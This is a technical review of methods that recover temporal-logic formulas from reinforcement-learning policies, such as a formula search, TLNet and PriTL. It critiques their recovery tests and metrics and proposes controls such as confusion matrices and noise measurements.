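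The method as a whole needs only one successful search per task, which is a much easier standard. Random samples of the same sizes would include the ground truth at least once in 96% of attempts for parking, 91% for navigation and 58% for capture-the-flag. They would therefore recover the formula in all three environments about half the time. With the larger count for capture-the-flag, this falls to 28%.

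These figures assume that the ground truth always scores best once evaluated. That may be too generous, since one capture-the-flag search stopped one bit away from the ground truth. If the correct formula sometimes trains badly and scores poorly, random sampling would succeed less often than the table shows. The calculation also assumes that the published shares count each formula once.

Local search also evaluates clusters of similar formulas, unlike random sampling. A closer control would keep the search's moves and remove only the guidance. With 96 candidates, the experimenter can store every score, shuffle all but the ground truth's, and rerun the search thousands of times. If the search succeeds as often with shuffled scores as with the real ones, the scores of wrong formulas aren't helping it.

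The parking result is therefore better evidence about the score than about the search. One successful parking search evaluated 28 candidates, and if the scores were pure noise, the ground truth would rank first among them only one time in 28. This reasoning fails if the ground truth had a built-in advantage, and it also requires a strict standard of match. If the experimenter accepts all six parking formulas that can share the same episodes, a random third of the candidates contains at least one of them 92% of the time.

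### The inverse crime

The ground truth had some built-in advantages. The target and the candidates share the same predicates, template, learning algorithm, and way of turning a formula into a reward.

The same issue comes up in inverse problems, where researchers infer a cause from measurements, such as the shape of an object from the waves it scatters. They use a forward model to predict the measurements each possible cause would produce, then look for the cause whose predicted measurements match the actual ones. The formula search works the same way, with reinforcement learning as its forward model.

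Colton and Kress coined the term "inverse crime" for using the same model both to create synthetic data and to invert them. According to *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2018), they warned that this could make the inversion trivial. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) notes that it can also hide a method's shortcomings. For example, if a bug removed the crash penalty from every reward in the parking task, the target and all the candidates would have the same bug. The search might then still recover the formula, even though the target had never learned the constraint properly.

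Using the same model is still a sensible first test. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, on mapping the electrical conductivity inside an object, calls it natural but recommends an independent forward model for later tests. At the very least, the simulated data should come from a much finer mesh (the grid of small elements used in the calculation), and the reconstruction program should have no information about that mesh. The search in the parking task has a similar advantage, because it receives the exact thresholds used to train the target.

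Wirgin defends the inverse crime, partly because failures under such easy conditions are informative. In one of his examples, the task is to locate a mirror from the wave it reflects, which has wave number k. Even when the model is exactly right, positions spaced π/k apart fit the measurement equally well. If the mirror is at 0.5 and k is 10, the positions between 0 and 1 that fit are 0.19, 0.50 and 0.81. A second measurement with k = 13 fits 0.02, 0.26, 0.50, 0.74 and 0.98, so only 0.50 fits both. In the same way, a recovery test can reveal that formulas are indistinguishable in one environment and suggest an experiment that would distinguish them.

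He also shows that using an independent model can bias the result. If the data follow a quadratic rule but the method assumes a linear one, the recovered value is φ + (a₂/a₁)φ², where φ is the true value and a₁ and a₂ are the coefficients of the linear and quadratic terms. With φ = 0.5 and a₂/a₁ = 0.2, the method recovers 0.55, which is 10% too high even with perfect measurements. A mismatch should do less harm in a formula search, because there are only 96 possible answers and the divergences can all shift somewhat without changing which formula comes first. But if the top two scores are close, as in capture-the-flag, a small mismatch could reverse their order.

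The intended use of the method determines how much of the shared construction is a problem. *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) argues that training data and real measurements often come from very similar conditions, perhaps even the same device. Yuasa and colleagues have in mind developers who want to understand a policy they are training. Those developers would know the learning algorithm, so using the same one for the candidates is realistic. They would be much less likely to know the right predicates and thresholds, or that the policy's aim fits the template.

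Shared construction also matters less when the test compares two methods. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* used the same process to generate its training and test data, but it aimed to compare several ways of measuring a network's error. The comparison still held when the test images were blurred by different amounts. Similarly, a recovery test could show that one scoring rule beats another even if both success rates are too high.

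### Why a divergence of zero needs an explanation

The ground truth's divergence is printed as 0.00 in parking and navigation. The capture-the-flag results include values as small as 8.00×10⁻⁸, so 0.00 presumably stands for an even smaller value. For two normal distributions with the same spread, a divergence of 10⁻⁹ puts their averages about 0.00004 standard deviations apart. To the printed precision, the candidate and the target have identical action probabilities at the sampled states that carry weight.

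Independently trained networks would rarely agree this closely. They start from different random weights and learn from different episodes, so they usually differ even when they drive equally well. In navigation, each formula had only one replicate, so picking the closest of several can't explain the result there.

There are several possible explanations:

- The search may have used the target policy itself as the candidate for the ground-truth formula.
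- The target and the candidate may have had the same random seed and settings, which can make two training runs identical.
- The program may have compared actions after limiting them to the allowed range, so that two policies that both steer as far left as possible look the same. This would have to happen at nearly every sampled state.
- The value may have been rounded from something as large as 0.004. That would be larger than the divergences of the wrong formulas, which are around 0.0005, so the ranking would make no sense.

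The paper doesn't say whether the target and the candidates shared seeds or a trained model, and the zeros alone don't prove that they did. A reader could check the code linked from the paper to see which seed each training run receives, and whether the program loads a saved policy when it reaches the training formula. Training a new policy on the ground truth with a fresh seed and measuring its divergence from the old target would test this directly and take little compute.

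If the target was reused, the ground truth would rank first even under a poor measure, because any sensible measure gives a distance of zero between a policy and itself. The parking result would then be weak evidence for the score as well as for the search. The navigation result would still suggest that the search can reach the target. In capture-the-flag, the divergence is above zero, so the candidate was probably not an exact copy.

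### Measuring the noise from training

Even with independent seeds, one score per formula isn't enough, because training noise could be larger than the gap between formulas. The experimenter should train several new policies on the ground truth and several on its closest rival, then measure how far each one is from the target.

With five ground-truth policies and five rival policies, every ground-truth policy would beat every rival once in 252 attempts if the two formulas were equally good, because there are 252 ways to choose which five of ten policies come first. With three of each, it would happen once in 20. In capture-the-flag, where the top two scores are close, five of each would be a good minimum.

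The new policies also show what counts as a good score, which a reader can't judge from the number alone. If policies trained on the ground truth usually have divergences between 0.08 and 0.15, a candidate at 0.12 is as close as anyone could expect.

### Testing many formulas with a confusion matrix

A program that ignored the policy and always returned "reach the goal and avoid the other two things" would pass the tests in both parking and navigation. Training target policies on many different formulas would rule this out.

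Cognitive scientists have a similar problem when they fit competing models to people's choices. Wilson and Collins (2019) give a beginner's guide to this kind of modeling in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. A standard check is model recovery, in which researchers simulate data from each model, fit all the models to each simulated dataset, and record how often each model fits best. *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities*, for example, simulated 200 virtual participants for each model. The results form a confusion matrix, whose diagonal shows how often the best-fitting model is the one that produced the data. If recovery were perfect, every proportion on the diagonal would be 1.

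Here is a small matrix for the parking task with invented numbers. The experimenter trains 20 targets on each of three formulas and runs the search once on each target. The formulas are:

- strict: F(goal) ∧ G(¬other car ∧ ¬wall)
- loose: F(goal) ∧ G(¬other car ∨ ¬wall)
- catch-all: F(¬goal) ∧ G(¬other car ∨ ¬wall)

| Target trained on | Search returned strict | Search returned loose | Search returned catch-all |
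|---|---|---|---|
| strict | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| loose | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| catch-all | 0 | 0 | 20 |

As the rows show, the search recovers the strict formula 75% of the time, loose 45% and catch-all 100%. A test that used only the strict formula would miss the poor result for loose. The search often returns strict for targets trained on loose, perhaps because a car that avoids one hazard tends to avoid both. Counting strict and loose as the same answer raises the success rate to 85% for targets trained on strict and 80% for those trained on loose.

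Someone who uses the method on a new agent needs the columns instead, because they know what the search returned but not whether it is right. The search returned catch-all 27 times and was correct 20 times (74%). It returned loose 11 times and was correct 9 times (82%), even though it recovered fewer than half of the loose targets. *The value of confidence*, a study of how people learn without feedback, reports both kinds of probability, based on 250 simulated datasets for each model and parameter setting.

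The column figures depend on how common each formula is. The invented test has equal numbers of all three, but few people would train an agent on a catch-all. If 45% of real agents had the strict formula, 45% the loose one and 10% the catch-all, then a returned catch-all would be correct only 39% of the time:

0.10 × 1.00 / (0.45 × 0.15 + 0.45 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 1.00) = 0.39

The choice of formulas can make the test easy or hard. *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings* deliberately used settings where two families of models made very similar predictions, with an average correlation of 0.94. Good recovery there would be more convincing than for models that are easy to tell apart. For formulas, the hard cases include pairs that differ by one bit. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* aimed for realism instead. It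 simulated 12 models with parameters estimated from its participants, and used the 12×12 matrix to check that its two families of models were not confused. The equivalent for formulas would be to choose the kinds of goals that developers give their agents.

Twenty targets per formula still give only rough estimates. With 15 successes out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. All 20 targets also have to come from separate training runs.

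### A full matrix for three predicates

With three predicates, the experimenter can avoid searching. Half of the 96 parking candidates are already violated at the start, so they can't serve as ground truths. Training five policies on each of the other 48 takes 240 runs. By comparison, the eight published parking searches evaluated about 257 formulas in total, counting repeats.

Each of the 240 policies can then be used as the target in turn. The program compares it with policies from the other runs and returns the closest formula. The target's own formula has only four policies left once the target is excluded, so the program should use four for every formula. A formula with five would have an extra chance of a lucky match. The program should also compare all the policies at the same states.

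The result is a matrix with 48 rows and no search errors. If the score fails here, a better search won't help. If the score does well, the experimenter can run the local search on the stored policies to see how many correct answers the search misses. This separates failures of the score from failures of the search, which the published success rates combine, and requires roughly the same resources as the original experiment.

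### Making the target less like the candidates

Fresh seeds remove only one of the things that the target and the candidates share. The experimenter can change the others one at a time, so that a drop in recovery has an identifiable cause. *AdjointFlow* (2026) does something similar for inverse problems in wave physics. Its scattering model learned from data made by an 8th-order numerical solver, and its tests then used data from less precise 4th- and 6th-order solvers. For the parking task, the changes could look like this:

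| What the target and candidates share | Change to the target |
|---|---|
| Random seeds | Train it with fresh seeds |
| Learning algorithm | Use PPO instead of SAC |
| Reward | Give 1 for satisfying the formula and 0 otherwise |
| Thresholds | Train with 1.2, 2.5 and 5, but give the search 1, 3 and 4 |
| Template | Require two goals in a set order |

Changing the algorithm will probably raise the divergences even if the aims stay the same. For example, one algorithm might produce more varied actions than the other. If the candidates' actions always have twice the standard deviation of the target's, every candidate's KL divergence rises by about 0.81. This constant shift doesn't affect the ranking, so the test should be based on which formula ranks first rather than on the raw score. In practice, the spread will vary between states and candidates, which could change the ranking. If it does,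 the score partly reflects how the algorithm varies its actions.

When the thresholds differ, no candidate is exactly right, so the experimenter has to decide in advance that the formula with the same structure as the known specification counts as correct. This case is closer to real use, where the person who picks the predicates has to guess what distance the agent treats as too close.

A ground truth outside the template is the most demanding case, because the correct response is that no candidate fits. The search can't give that response, since it always returns the best formula it found, however poor the match. The experimenter could add it by using the noise measurements to set a threshold. If policies trained on the correct formula usually score between 0.08 and 0.15, the experimenter might reject any answer above 0.2. If the target requires the agent to reach two goals in order, the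 best score might be 0.6, and the method would then correctly report no match.

The cutoff should be tested on targets that were not used to choose it. The test should include targets outside the template and searches with irrelevant predicates in the list. Adding a "no match" column to the confusion matrix shows how often the method rejects correct formulas and how often it rejects incorrect ones.

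## Policies that were not trained on a formula

Developers usually train agents on an ordinary reward, such as points for progress and a penalty for crashing, so there is no ground-truth formula to recover. The search can still run on these agents because it trains its candidate policies on formulas, whatever reward the target agent was trained on.

When a policy was not trained on a formula, the experimenter has no original formula to compare the final answer with, and can only judge whether the answer fits the reward and the agent's observed behaviour. The poster by Yuasa and colleagues therefore lists its results for formula-trained targets under "Ground-Truth Recovery" and its one result for a non-formal target under "Plausible Explanations".

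### A robot trained on an ordinary reward

Yuasa and colleagues trained a second robot in the navigation task without using a formula. They rewarded it according to its distance from the goal and whether it reached the goal or a hazard, with no penalty for hitting the vase. The trained robot reached the goal about 60% of the time and occasionally hit the vase. A person who knew the reward would probably describe the robot's aim as F(goal) ∧ G(¬hazard), but the search can't return this formula because every candidate has to include all three predicates (goal, hazard and vase).

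The best formula it found was

F(goal ∨ ¬vase) ∧ G(¬hazard)

Yuasa and colleagues give two reasons for the odd-looking task clause. The robot often missed the goal and sometimes hit the vase, and the method can't drop a predicate, so "vase" had to appear somewhere in the formula. They say they expected the constraint clause because the robot had learned to avoid hazards.

The task clause is true in any episode where the robot is outside the vase for at least one step, and it is normally outside at the first step, so a robot that never moved would satisfy the clause. The formula mentions the goal but doesn't require the robot to go there, so it leaves out the main behavior the reward encouraged.

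The requirement that the formula include "vase" doesn't explain this. F(goal ∧ ¬vase) ∧ G(¬hazard) also includes it, and nearly matches the hand-written description by requiring the robot to reach the goal while clear of the vase. It differs from the winning formula by only one bit flip, so the search probably evaluated and rejected it.

The 60% success rate is not a good defence of the catch-all either, because it would justify one for any agent that sometimes fails. A better explanation may be that the target was unsuitable. Yuasa and colleagues list as a limitation that their method assumes near-optimal policies, and a robot that misses its goal in 40% of episodes may be too far from optimal.

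The constraint clause is more convincing. Only 8 of the 96 candidates have exactly G(¬hazard) as their constraint, so a random choice would rarely produce it. But the paper doesn't report how often the robot entered a hazard. If half of its failures ended in a hazard, the constraint would hold in only 80% of episodes.

### Three formulas with almost the same score

The eight searches ended at three formulas.

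| Formula returned | Searches | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| F(goal ∨ ¬vase) ∧ G(¬hazard) | 1 | 3.0501×10⁻⁴ |
| F(¬goal) ∧ G(¬hazard ∨ ¬vase) | 5 | 3.0504×10⁻⁴ |
| F(goal ∨ hazard) ∧ G(¬vase) | 2 | 3.0508×10⁻⁴ |

All three formulas tie when their divergences are rounded to three digits, the precision the paper uses elsewhere. The first leads the second by about 0.01%, based on one training run per formula and no estimate of the noise. If retraining typically changed a formula's score by just 1%, separating the top two by two standard errors would take about 80,000 policies per formula.

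The tie matters because the formulas describe very different behaviour. The second requires the robot to be away from the goal at some time, which is true as soon as it starts. The third allows the robot to finish in a hazard and forbids it to touch the vase, although the reward penalised hazards and ignored the vase. If the third formula's value had been 0.03% lower, the method would have returned it as the explanation.

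Agreement between searches doesn't help here, since five of the eight returned the second formula. Those five should also have evaluated F(goal) ∧ G(¬hazard ∧ ¬vase) during expansion, unless they ran out of moves. The search recovered this formula for the formula-trained robot, so the return filter probably didn't remove it. It apparently matched the goal-seeking robot less well than the second formula, which doesn't require the robot to reach the goal.

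The score may not distinguish between any of these candidates. For the formula-trained robot, a wrong formula had a divergence of 2.64×10⁻⁴, which is lower than the best result here. The two targets weight states differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think 3.05×10⁻⁴ is a close match.

Two small experiments would help explain the odd result. One is to score an untrained network against the target. If it also scores near 3.05×10⁻⁴, the candidates' training has made no measurable difference. The other is to remove the predicate "vase" from the list, which leaves eight candidates, including F(goal) ∧ G(¬hazard). Training five policies for each would take 40 runs. If the hand-written formula then ranked first by a clear margin, the extra predicate would be the likely cause. If F(¬goal) still ranked first, the problem would be in the score or the target.

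### Learning a weighted formula from episodes

TLNet, which Yuasa and colleagues published in IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters, is a neural network whose weights can be read as a formula, so it doesn't require training a new policy for each candidate formula. The formula can leave out predicates. Fitting the network took two to three minutes on average.

The formulas are in weighted signal temporal logic. Ordinary signal temporal logic can put time limits on F and G. For example, *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) uses it to express "reach a goal within five seconds" while staying in a safe region. The weighted version also gives each part of a formula a number for its importance. *Neural Network for Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (2021) had already combined this logic with neural networks. TLNet applies F and G to the whole episode, so it uses the weights but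 not the time limits.

For each target, Yuasa and colleagues recorded 500 episodes from the trained policy and 500 from a policy that moves at random. TLNet used 80% of them for fitting and 20% for evaluation. It looks for a formula with positive robustness on the target's episodes and negative robustness on the random ones, in four stages:

1. The predicate filter calculates, for each predicate, the shares of episodes in which it is always, sometimes and never true. If the cosine similarity between the target's shares and the random policy's is at least 0.99, the predicate goes.
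2. The network starts with a weight for every possible position of every remaining predicate and its negation, in both clauses. With eight predicates there are 256 weights. Training adjusts them to separate the two sets of episodes.
3. Two penalties during training (regularisation) discourage the network from using the same predicate in both clauses or repeating it in several groups within a clause.
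4. Pruning removes the smallest weight, retrains the network and repeats. It stops after a set number of rounds, or when either clause is down to one weight.

The stopping rule keeps both clauses, so TLNet will tend to return a constraint even for an agent that has none. A constraint clause in its output is therefore not evidence that the agent learned a constraint.

TLNet uses only episodes, so its result also depends on what it compares them with. Yuasa and colleagues raised the same objection to earlier methods.

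### Seven scenarios without a ground-truth formula

Yuasa and colleagues tested TLNet on seven policies. Five played capture-the-flag, with a reward of 1 for capturing the flag, −1 for being captured and −0.01 per step. Four of the scenarios also gave 0.5 for killing the opposing red agent. Depending on the scenario, the red agent pursued the flag ("capture"), pursued the blue agent ("fight"), defended its border ("patrol") or switched between the first two ("mix"). In Fetch Push, a robot arm had to push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle. In the new navigation task, a robot had to reach a goal while a chaser pursued it.

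They fitted TLNet ten times to each policy. These were the most common results.

| Scenario | Task clause | Constraint clause | Runs | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | F(blue at flag) | G(0.30 blue at flag ∨ 0.70 ¬red at flag) | 60% | 0.95 |
| Capture, no kill reward | F(blue at flag) | G(0.31 blue at flag ∨ 0.69 ¬red at flag) | 80% | 0.95 |
| Mix | F(blue at flag) | G(0.44 blue at flag ∨ 0.56 ¬red at flag) | 60% | 0.87 |
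| Fight | F(blue at flag) | G(0.33 blue at flag ∨ 0.67 ¬contact) | 70% | 0.94 |
| Patrol | F(blue at flag) | G(0.52 blue at flag ∨ 0.48 ¬red in blue territory) | 70% | 0.95 |
| Fetch Push | F(block at target) | G(0.41 grip at block ∨ 0.59 block at target) | 100% | 0.99 |
| Navigation | F(goal) | G(¬chaser) | 70% | 0.97 |

All seven contain the expected task clause, which is much better than the 2024 result for the non-formal robot. The navigation formula is exactly what a person would write from the task description.

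The predicate lists also included deliberately irrelevant conditions, such as the red agent's distance from an obstacle and the distance between a hazard and the vase. TLNet and the three baseline methods all left these out of their most common formulas, which suggests that this part of the test was fairly easy.

In Fetch Push, TLNet missed the expected constraint that the gripper should not touch the obstacle. Yuasa and colleagues think the gripper rarely touched it in the recorded episodes, and their poster lists constraints that are rarely violated as a general weakness of the method.

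The filter could cause this even when the agent has clearly learned the constraint. Suppose the gripper touches the obstacle in 2% of the target's episodes and 10% of the random ones. The target touches it one-fifth as often, but the cosine similarity is 0.996, so the filter would remove the predicate before training began.

The decision-tree baseline returned "the gripper never touches the obstacle" in all ten runs, with 99% accuracy. That formula could not separate the target's episodes from the random ones if contact were rare in both. The tree may have used a different distance threshold, or its formula may describe the random episodes instead of the target's.

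The first two capture-the-flag scenarios differ only in the reward for killing the red agent. Yuasa and colleagues argue that removing this reward shouldn't change the best policy, because the blue agent has to defend its flag anyway. TLNet produced nearly identical formulas for the two policies, which is a good sign for its stability. But they don't report how often each policy killed the red agent, so a reader can't tell whether the two policies behaved the same way.

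The weight on "¬red at flag" is higher in Capture (0.70) than in Mix (0.56), which Yuasa and colleagues attribute to a more defensive blue agent. The paper does not report how much the weights varied across the ten runs. The red agents also behave differently in the two scenarios, so the weights may partly reflect the opponent's behavior.

### What accuracy and the other metrics measure

Yuasa and colleagues report four measures:

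- Accuracy is the share of evaluation episodes that the method assigns to the right set.
- Conciseness is 1/m for a clause with m predicates and 0 for a missing clause, averaged over the two clauses.
- Consistency is the share of runs that return a clause's most common version, divided by the number of different versions, again averaged over the two clauses. Weights don't count.
- Strictness is 1/(P − C + D) for each clause, where P is the number of predicates and negations available, C is the number of "and"s and D is the number of "or"s. A missing clause scores 0, and the result is the average over the two clauses.

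For example, if all ten navigation runs agree on the task clause, and seven agree on the constraint while the other three share one alternative, consistency is (1 + 0.7/2)/2 = 0.675. The published value is 0.68.

TLNet's conciseness ranged from 0.38 to 0.47, its consistency from 0.27 to 1.00 and its strictness from 0.10 to 0.12. Yuasa and colleagues report improvements of up to 1.9, 2.6 and 2.0 times over the baselines.

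Some of the published values don't follow from these definitions. The Fetch Push formula has one predicate in its task clause and two in its constraint, so its conciseness should be 0.75. The published value is 0.42, which fits 1/(m + 1) instead of 1/m. The strictness values are about twice what the definition gives. The decision tree's conciseness values also seem to be in the wrong order. Its Fight formula has one predicate in each clause, the shortest possible, so it should score 0.50 on the 1/(m + 1) scale, above TLNet's 0.39, but the table lists 0.12.

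A larger problem is that conciseness and strictness depend only on a formula's form. F(¬goal) gets the same scores as F(goal), so neither measure would have flagged the second formula in the 2024 navigation results.

Accuracy doesn't separate good formulas from bad ones well either, because a random walk is so easy to recognise. In navigation, STONE, a baseline that keeps only the largest weights, returned just F(goal) and had an accuracy of 0.96. TLNet's 0.97 is therefore almost no evidence for its extra constraint about the chaser. In Fight, STONE's F(blue at flag) matched TLNet's accuracy of 0.94 without any constraint. Yuasa and colleagues also tried comparison episodes in which the agent took the target's least likely actions, but this hardly changed the results. Episodes from a robot trained to reach the goal without any penalty for the chaser would make a more useful comparison, because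 they would differ from the target's episodes mainly in the constraint.

The reported accuracy may not apply to the formula as a person would read it. In Fetch Push, STONE returned G(block at target), "the block is always at the target", in every run. Yuasa and colleagues point out that this is impossible, since the task is to move the block there. Read literally, the formula rejects every episode and has an accuracy of 50%, but the paper reports 97%.

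The likely reason is that the network replaces the minimum and maximum in the robustness rules with smooth approximations. For G, it uses

Σ wᵢrᵢ exp(−rᵢ/σ) / Σ wᵢ exp(−rᵢ/σ)

where rᵢ is the robustness at step i, scaled to between −1 and 1, and wᵢ is the weight of that step. As σ approaches zero, the result approaches the true minimum. Yuasa and colleagues used σ = 0.5, because smaller values can make training unstable.

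In an invented episode of 100 equally weighted steps, robustness is −0.1 at one step and 0.5 at the other 99. The true minimum is −0.1, so the constraint fails, but the smooth version gives 0.48, a pass well above zero. The smooth version would turn negative only if at least 61 steps were at −0.1. With σ = 0.05, it gives about −0.10, which matches the true minimum.

At σ = 0.5, G is therefore closer to "on average" than to "always". This matters most for safety constraints, where a single violation may be all the reader cares about. According to the poster, the approximations affected the inferred constraints. TLNet users should recompute the final formula's accuracy with the exact minimum and maximum before treating the formula as a logical statement.

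### Checks that need no answer key

Without a ground-truth formula, the experimenter can still test whether an explanation is empty, unstable or wrong about a particular behaviour.

A vacuous formula is the easiest to detect. To detect one, the experimenter evaluates each clause on the target and on agents with no relevant skill. This check might give the following results for the 2024 navigation robot, which starts away from the vase, the goal and the hazards. The percentages below 100% are invented, except for the target's 60% success rate.

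| Clause | Target | Random robot | Robot that stands still |
|---|---|---|---|
| F(goal ∨ ¬vase) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| F(goal) | 60% | 2% | 0% |
| G(¬hazard) | 95% | 40% | 100% |

The first clause is true for every robot, so it gives no information about the target. F(goal) holds less often but describes the target far better. G(¬hazard) separates the target from the random robot but not from the stationary one. This is normal for a constraint and is a reason to judge it together with the task. The experimenter can also delete one predicate at a time and check whether the truth value changes for any episode. Deleting "goal" from the first clause changes nothing, so the clause isn't really about the goal.

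Episodes that the method didn't use for fitting show whether the formula still holds. They should include new starting positions and situations where the agent could easily violate the constraint, such as when an obstacle is directly between the gripper and the block. Competent agents with different aims should also satisfy the formula clearly less often, to rule out a formula so general that it fits almost any competent agent.

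A test of stability over seeds has to repeat every stage that involves chance. TLNet's consistency score covers repeated fits to one policy, but not fits to new policies trained on the same reward. For the 2024 search, the experimenter would also retrain the candidates. If the top formula changes from one set of runs to the next, the experimenter should report a list of tied formulas. A stable formula can still be wrong. In the Mix scenario, the decision tree returned a formula containing G(blue at flag) in all ten runs, with a consistency of 1.00 and a higher accuracy than TLNet. G(blue at flag) means that the blue agent is always at the red flag, which is impossible because it starts elsewhere.

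Deliberately changing the reward is the closest substitute for a known formula. The experimenter may not know the correct formula, but can often predict how it should change. In the 2024 navigation task, one could add a penalty for hitting the vase, train a new robot and check that it hits the vase less often. "¬vase" should then move into the constraint clause. If the robot's collision rate falls from 15% to 1% and the formula stays the same, the method has missed a known change in behaviour. The experimenter can also make a change that does not affect behaviour, such as doubling every reward and adjusting the training settings to match. The formula should then stay the same. Both predictions should be written down before running the method, because it is easy to find a reason for almost any formula afterwards.

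Finally, the method needs a way to report that no formula fits. The earlier cutoff for formula-trained targets relied on policies trained on the correct formula, and no such policies exist here. The experimenter can instead train a second robot on the same ordinary reward and measure its divergence from the target, which shows how close two agents with the same aim usually come. An untrained network's divergence from the target gives the other end of the scale.

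Suppose the second robot has a divergence of 0.10, the untrained network 0.90 and the best formula's policy 0.60. The formula's policy has closed only three-eighths of the gap between the untrained network and the second robot. The predicates may be wrong, the robot's aim may not fit the template, or the robot may be weighing several rewards in a way that "eventually" and "always" can't express. A user who sees only the winning formula can't tell how poorly it fits, so the report should give all three divergences.

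## Recovery tests of other explanation methods

Researchers have also tested whether other explanation methods can recover a planted answer. The methods may receive a few recorded episodes, the whole policy or the inside of the network. The planted answer isn't always a single formula either, so success can mean quite different things across studies.

### Formulas from recorded episodes

In the earliest of these tests, from 2017, Kasenberg and Scheutz tried to recover two known formulas, one for a vacuum robot and one for an agent that keeps trying to reach a good state. For each formula, they gave their method three ten-step demonstrations and the environment's transition probabilities. The method never recovered the vacuum formula, and it recovered the other in all 20 runs only when it used the agent's actions.

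The method scores a formula by its violation cost, the smallest number of steps that must be deleted from an episode to make the formula true, with later steps counting for less. It then subtracts the violation cost for random behaviour. A genetic algorithm kept a population of 100 formulas and recombined them for 50 generations. A formula counted as found if no other formula in the same run was both shorter and better at explaining the demonstrations.

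In the vacuum task, the search generated the planted formula but then discarded it. With the agent's actions included, the planted formula scored −75.11 with five symbols, while G(F(roomClean)), "the room is clean again and again", scored −75.16 with three. Lower is better on both measures, so a longer search would not have recovered the planted formula. The vacuum environment has no randomness, so the three demonstrations were identical and provided less evidence than their number suggests.

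In the other task, the agent reached the good state once in 30 attempts. When the method used only the visited states, the correct formula and the formula that is always false had the same score to seven decimal places. The 2 successes in 20 runs therefore probably came from how the algorithm happened to break the tie.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, proposed a score that is much cheaper to compute. Their example is a robot on a grid that has to reach a charging tile without touching lava. If it steps in water, it must also visit a drying tile before it charges. The method receives demonstrations and the environment's dynamics, and returns the most probable formula from a pool of candidates. For each candidate it needs only two numbers: p, the share of demonstrations that satisfy the formula, and q, the chance that random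 actions satisfy it. The score is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The method rules out any formula with p below q. The score below for the parking task uses the success rates from the earlier invented report and invented values of q.

| Formula | p | q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F(¬goal) ∧ G(¬other car ∨ ¬wall), a catch-all | 100% | 95% | 0.05 |
| F(goal) | 90% | 2% | 3.20 |
| F(goal) ∧ G(¬other car ∧ ¬wall), the ground truth | 83% | 1% | 3.37 |

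The catch-all scores badly, even though the method doesn't train a policy for each candidate. But the method is weak on constraints. In this example, the ground truth gets the best score because half of the random cars that park also break the constraint. If only a quarter of them did, q would be 1.5% and the score 3.03, so the method would return F(goal) without the constraint. TLNet has a similar weakness with constraints that are rarely broken.

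Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also give a reason to plant formulas instead of rewards. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from demonstrations in a simpler version of the grid without water. An agent that maximised this reward avoided the lava and recharged. But when they removed one charging tile and kept the same reward and discount factor, the route that maximised the reward went through the lava. Testing the reward only in the original grid would not have revealed this problem.

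Two follow-ups made this line of work more practical. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) reduced the running time from exponential to polynomial in the length of an episode. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2021) extended the search to finite automata. The user still had to supply a small set of predicates in advance, as in the 2024 search.

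### State machines from a network's memory

Some policies are recurrent networks, which carry a vector of numbers from one step to the next as memory. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) tried to turn such networks into small state machines. They tested the method in environments where they knew the correct machine.

One of these environments, Mode Counter, switches between four hidden modes, and the agent has to choose the action that belongs to the current mode. It comes in three versions:

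- In Amnesia, the current observation is enough to choose the right action.
- In Blind, the observations contain no useful information, so the agent has to count steps.
- In Tracker, the agent needs both its memory and its observations.

Koul and colleagues knew the best policy for each version and trained networks to imitate it until the networks matched it on all the training data. This avoids a problem with the parking task, where the policy sometimes violates the formula it was trained on.

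The method needs access to the inside of the network. It trains two small autoencoders (networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it), one for the memory and one for the features of the observation. Each compresses its input into 4 or 8 units that can only take the values −1, 0 and +1. With four units, the memory can have at most 3⁴ = 81 different codes. The method inserts both autoencoders into the network, runs it, and records which code follows which. This gives a Moore machine, a state machine in which every state has one action. A standard algorithm then merges states that behave alike.

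In 11 of the 12 combinations of environment version and autoencoder size, the network with the autoencoders inserted played perfectly over 50 test episodes, in some cases after fine-tuning. In the other, it reached 98%. The compression therefore preserved the behaviour, which is necessary but not sufficient for recovering the machine. Koul and colleagues report that the method also accurately extracted the known machines.

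The three versions also lead to predictions that are easy to check. In Blind, all observations should merge into one, because none of them affects what the agent does. In Amnesia, the next state should depend only on the observation. However, the merging step removes any difference that doesn't affect behaviour, so two networks that store different information but always act alike should end up with the same machine, much like the policy-equivalent reward machines discussed earlier.

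Koul and colleagues then applied the method to six Atari games, where nobody knows the correct machine. A perfect Pong policy needed only three memory states and ten observations. In some games the network made no meaningful use of its memory, and in others it made none of its observations. These last two findings are easier to trust because Amnesia and Blind test the same two extremes with known answers. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) points out that the extraction doesn't depend on how the network learned its policy. Success on imitation-trained networks therefore has some bearing on networks trained with rewards.

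### What separates good policies from bad ones

A more recent tool, PriTL, looks for the difference between two groups of policies. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* and tested it on Frozen Lake, an 8×8 grid of slippery ice with two campsites (a and b) and several holes (h). The agent moves in its intended direction only a third of the time.

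Each test used ten policies trained on a correct task and ten trained on one or more weaker tasks. PriTL received the transition probabilities that each policy produces in the environment, along with the policy's group label. It then searched for the shortest formula that held for every policy in the first group and none in the second. The formulas include probabilities; for example, P>0.76[G(¬h)] means that the agent avoids all holes with a probability above 0.76.

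| Correct task | Weaker task or tasks | Formula returned |
|---|---|---|
| F(a) ∧ G(¬h) | F(a) | P>0.76[G(¬h)] |
| F(a) ∧ G(¬h) | F(a); G(¬h) | P>0.76[¬h U a] |
| FG(a) ∧ G(¬h) | F(a) ∧ G(¬h) | P>0.49[FG(a)] or P>0.49[GF(a)] |
| GF(a) ∧ GF(¬a) ∧ G(¬h) | FG(a) ∧ G(¬h) | P>0.5[GF(¬a)] |
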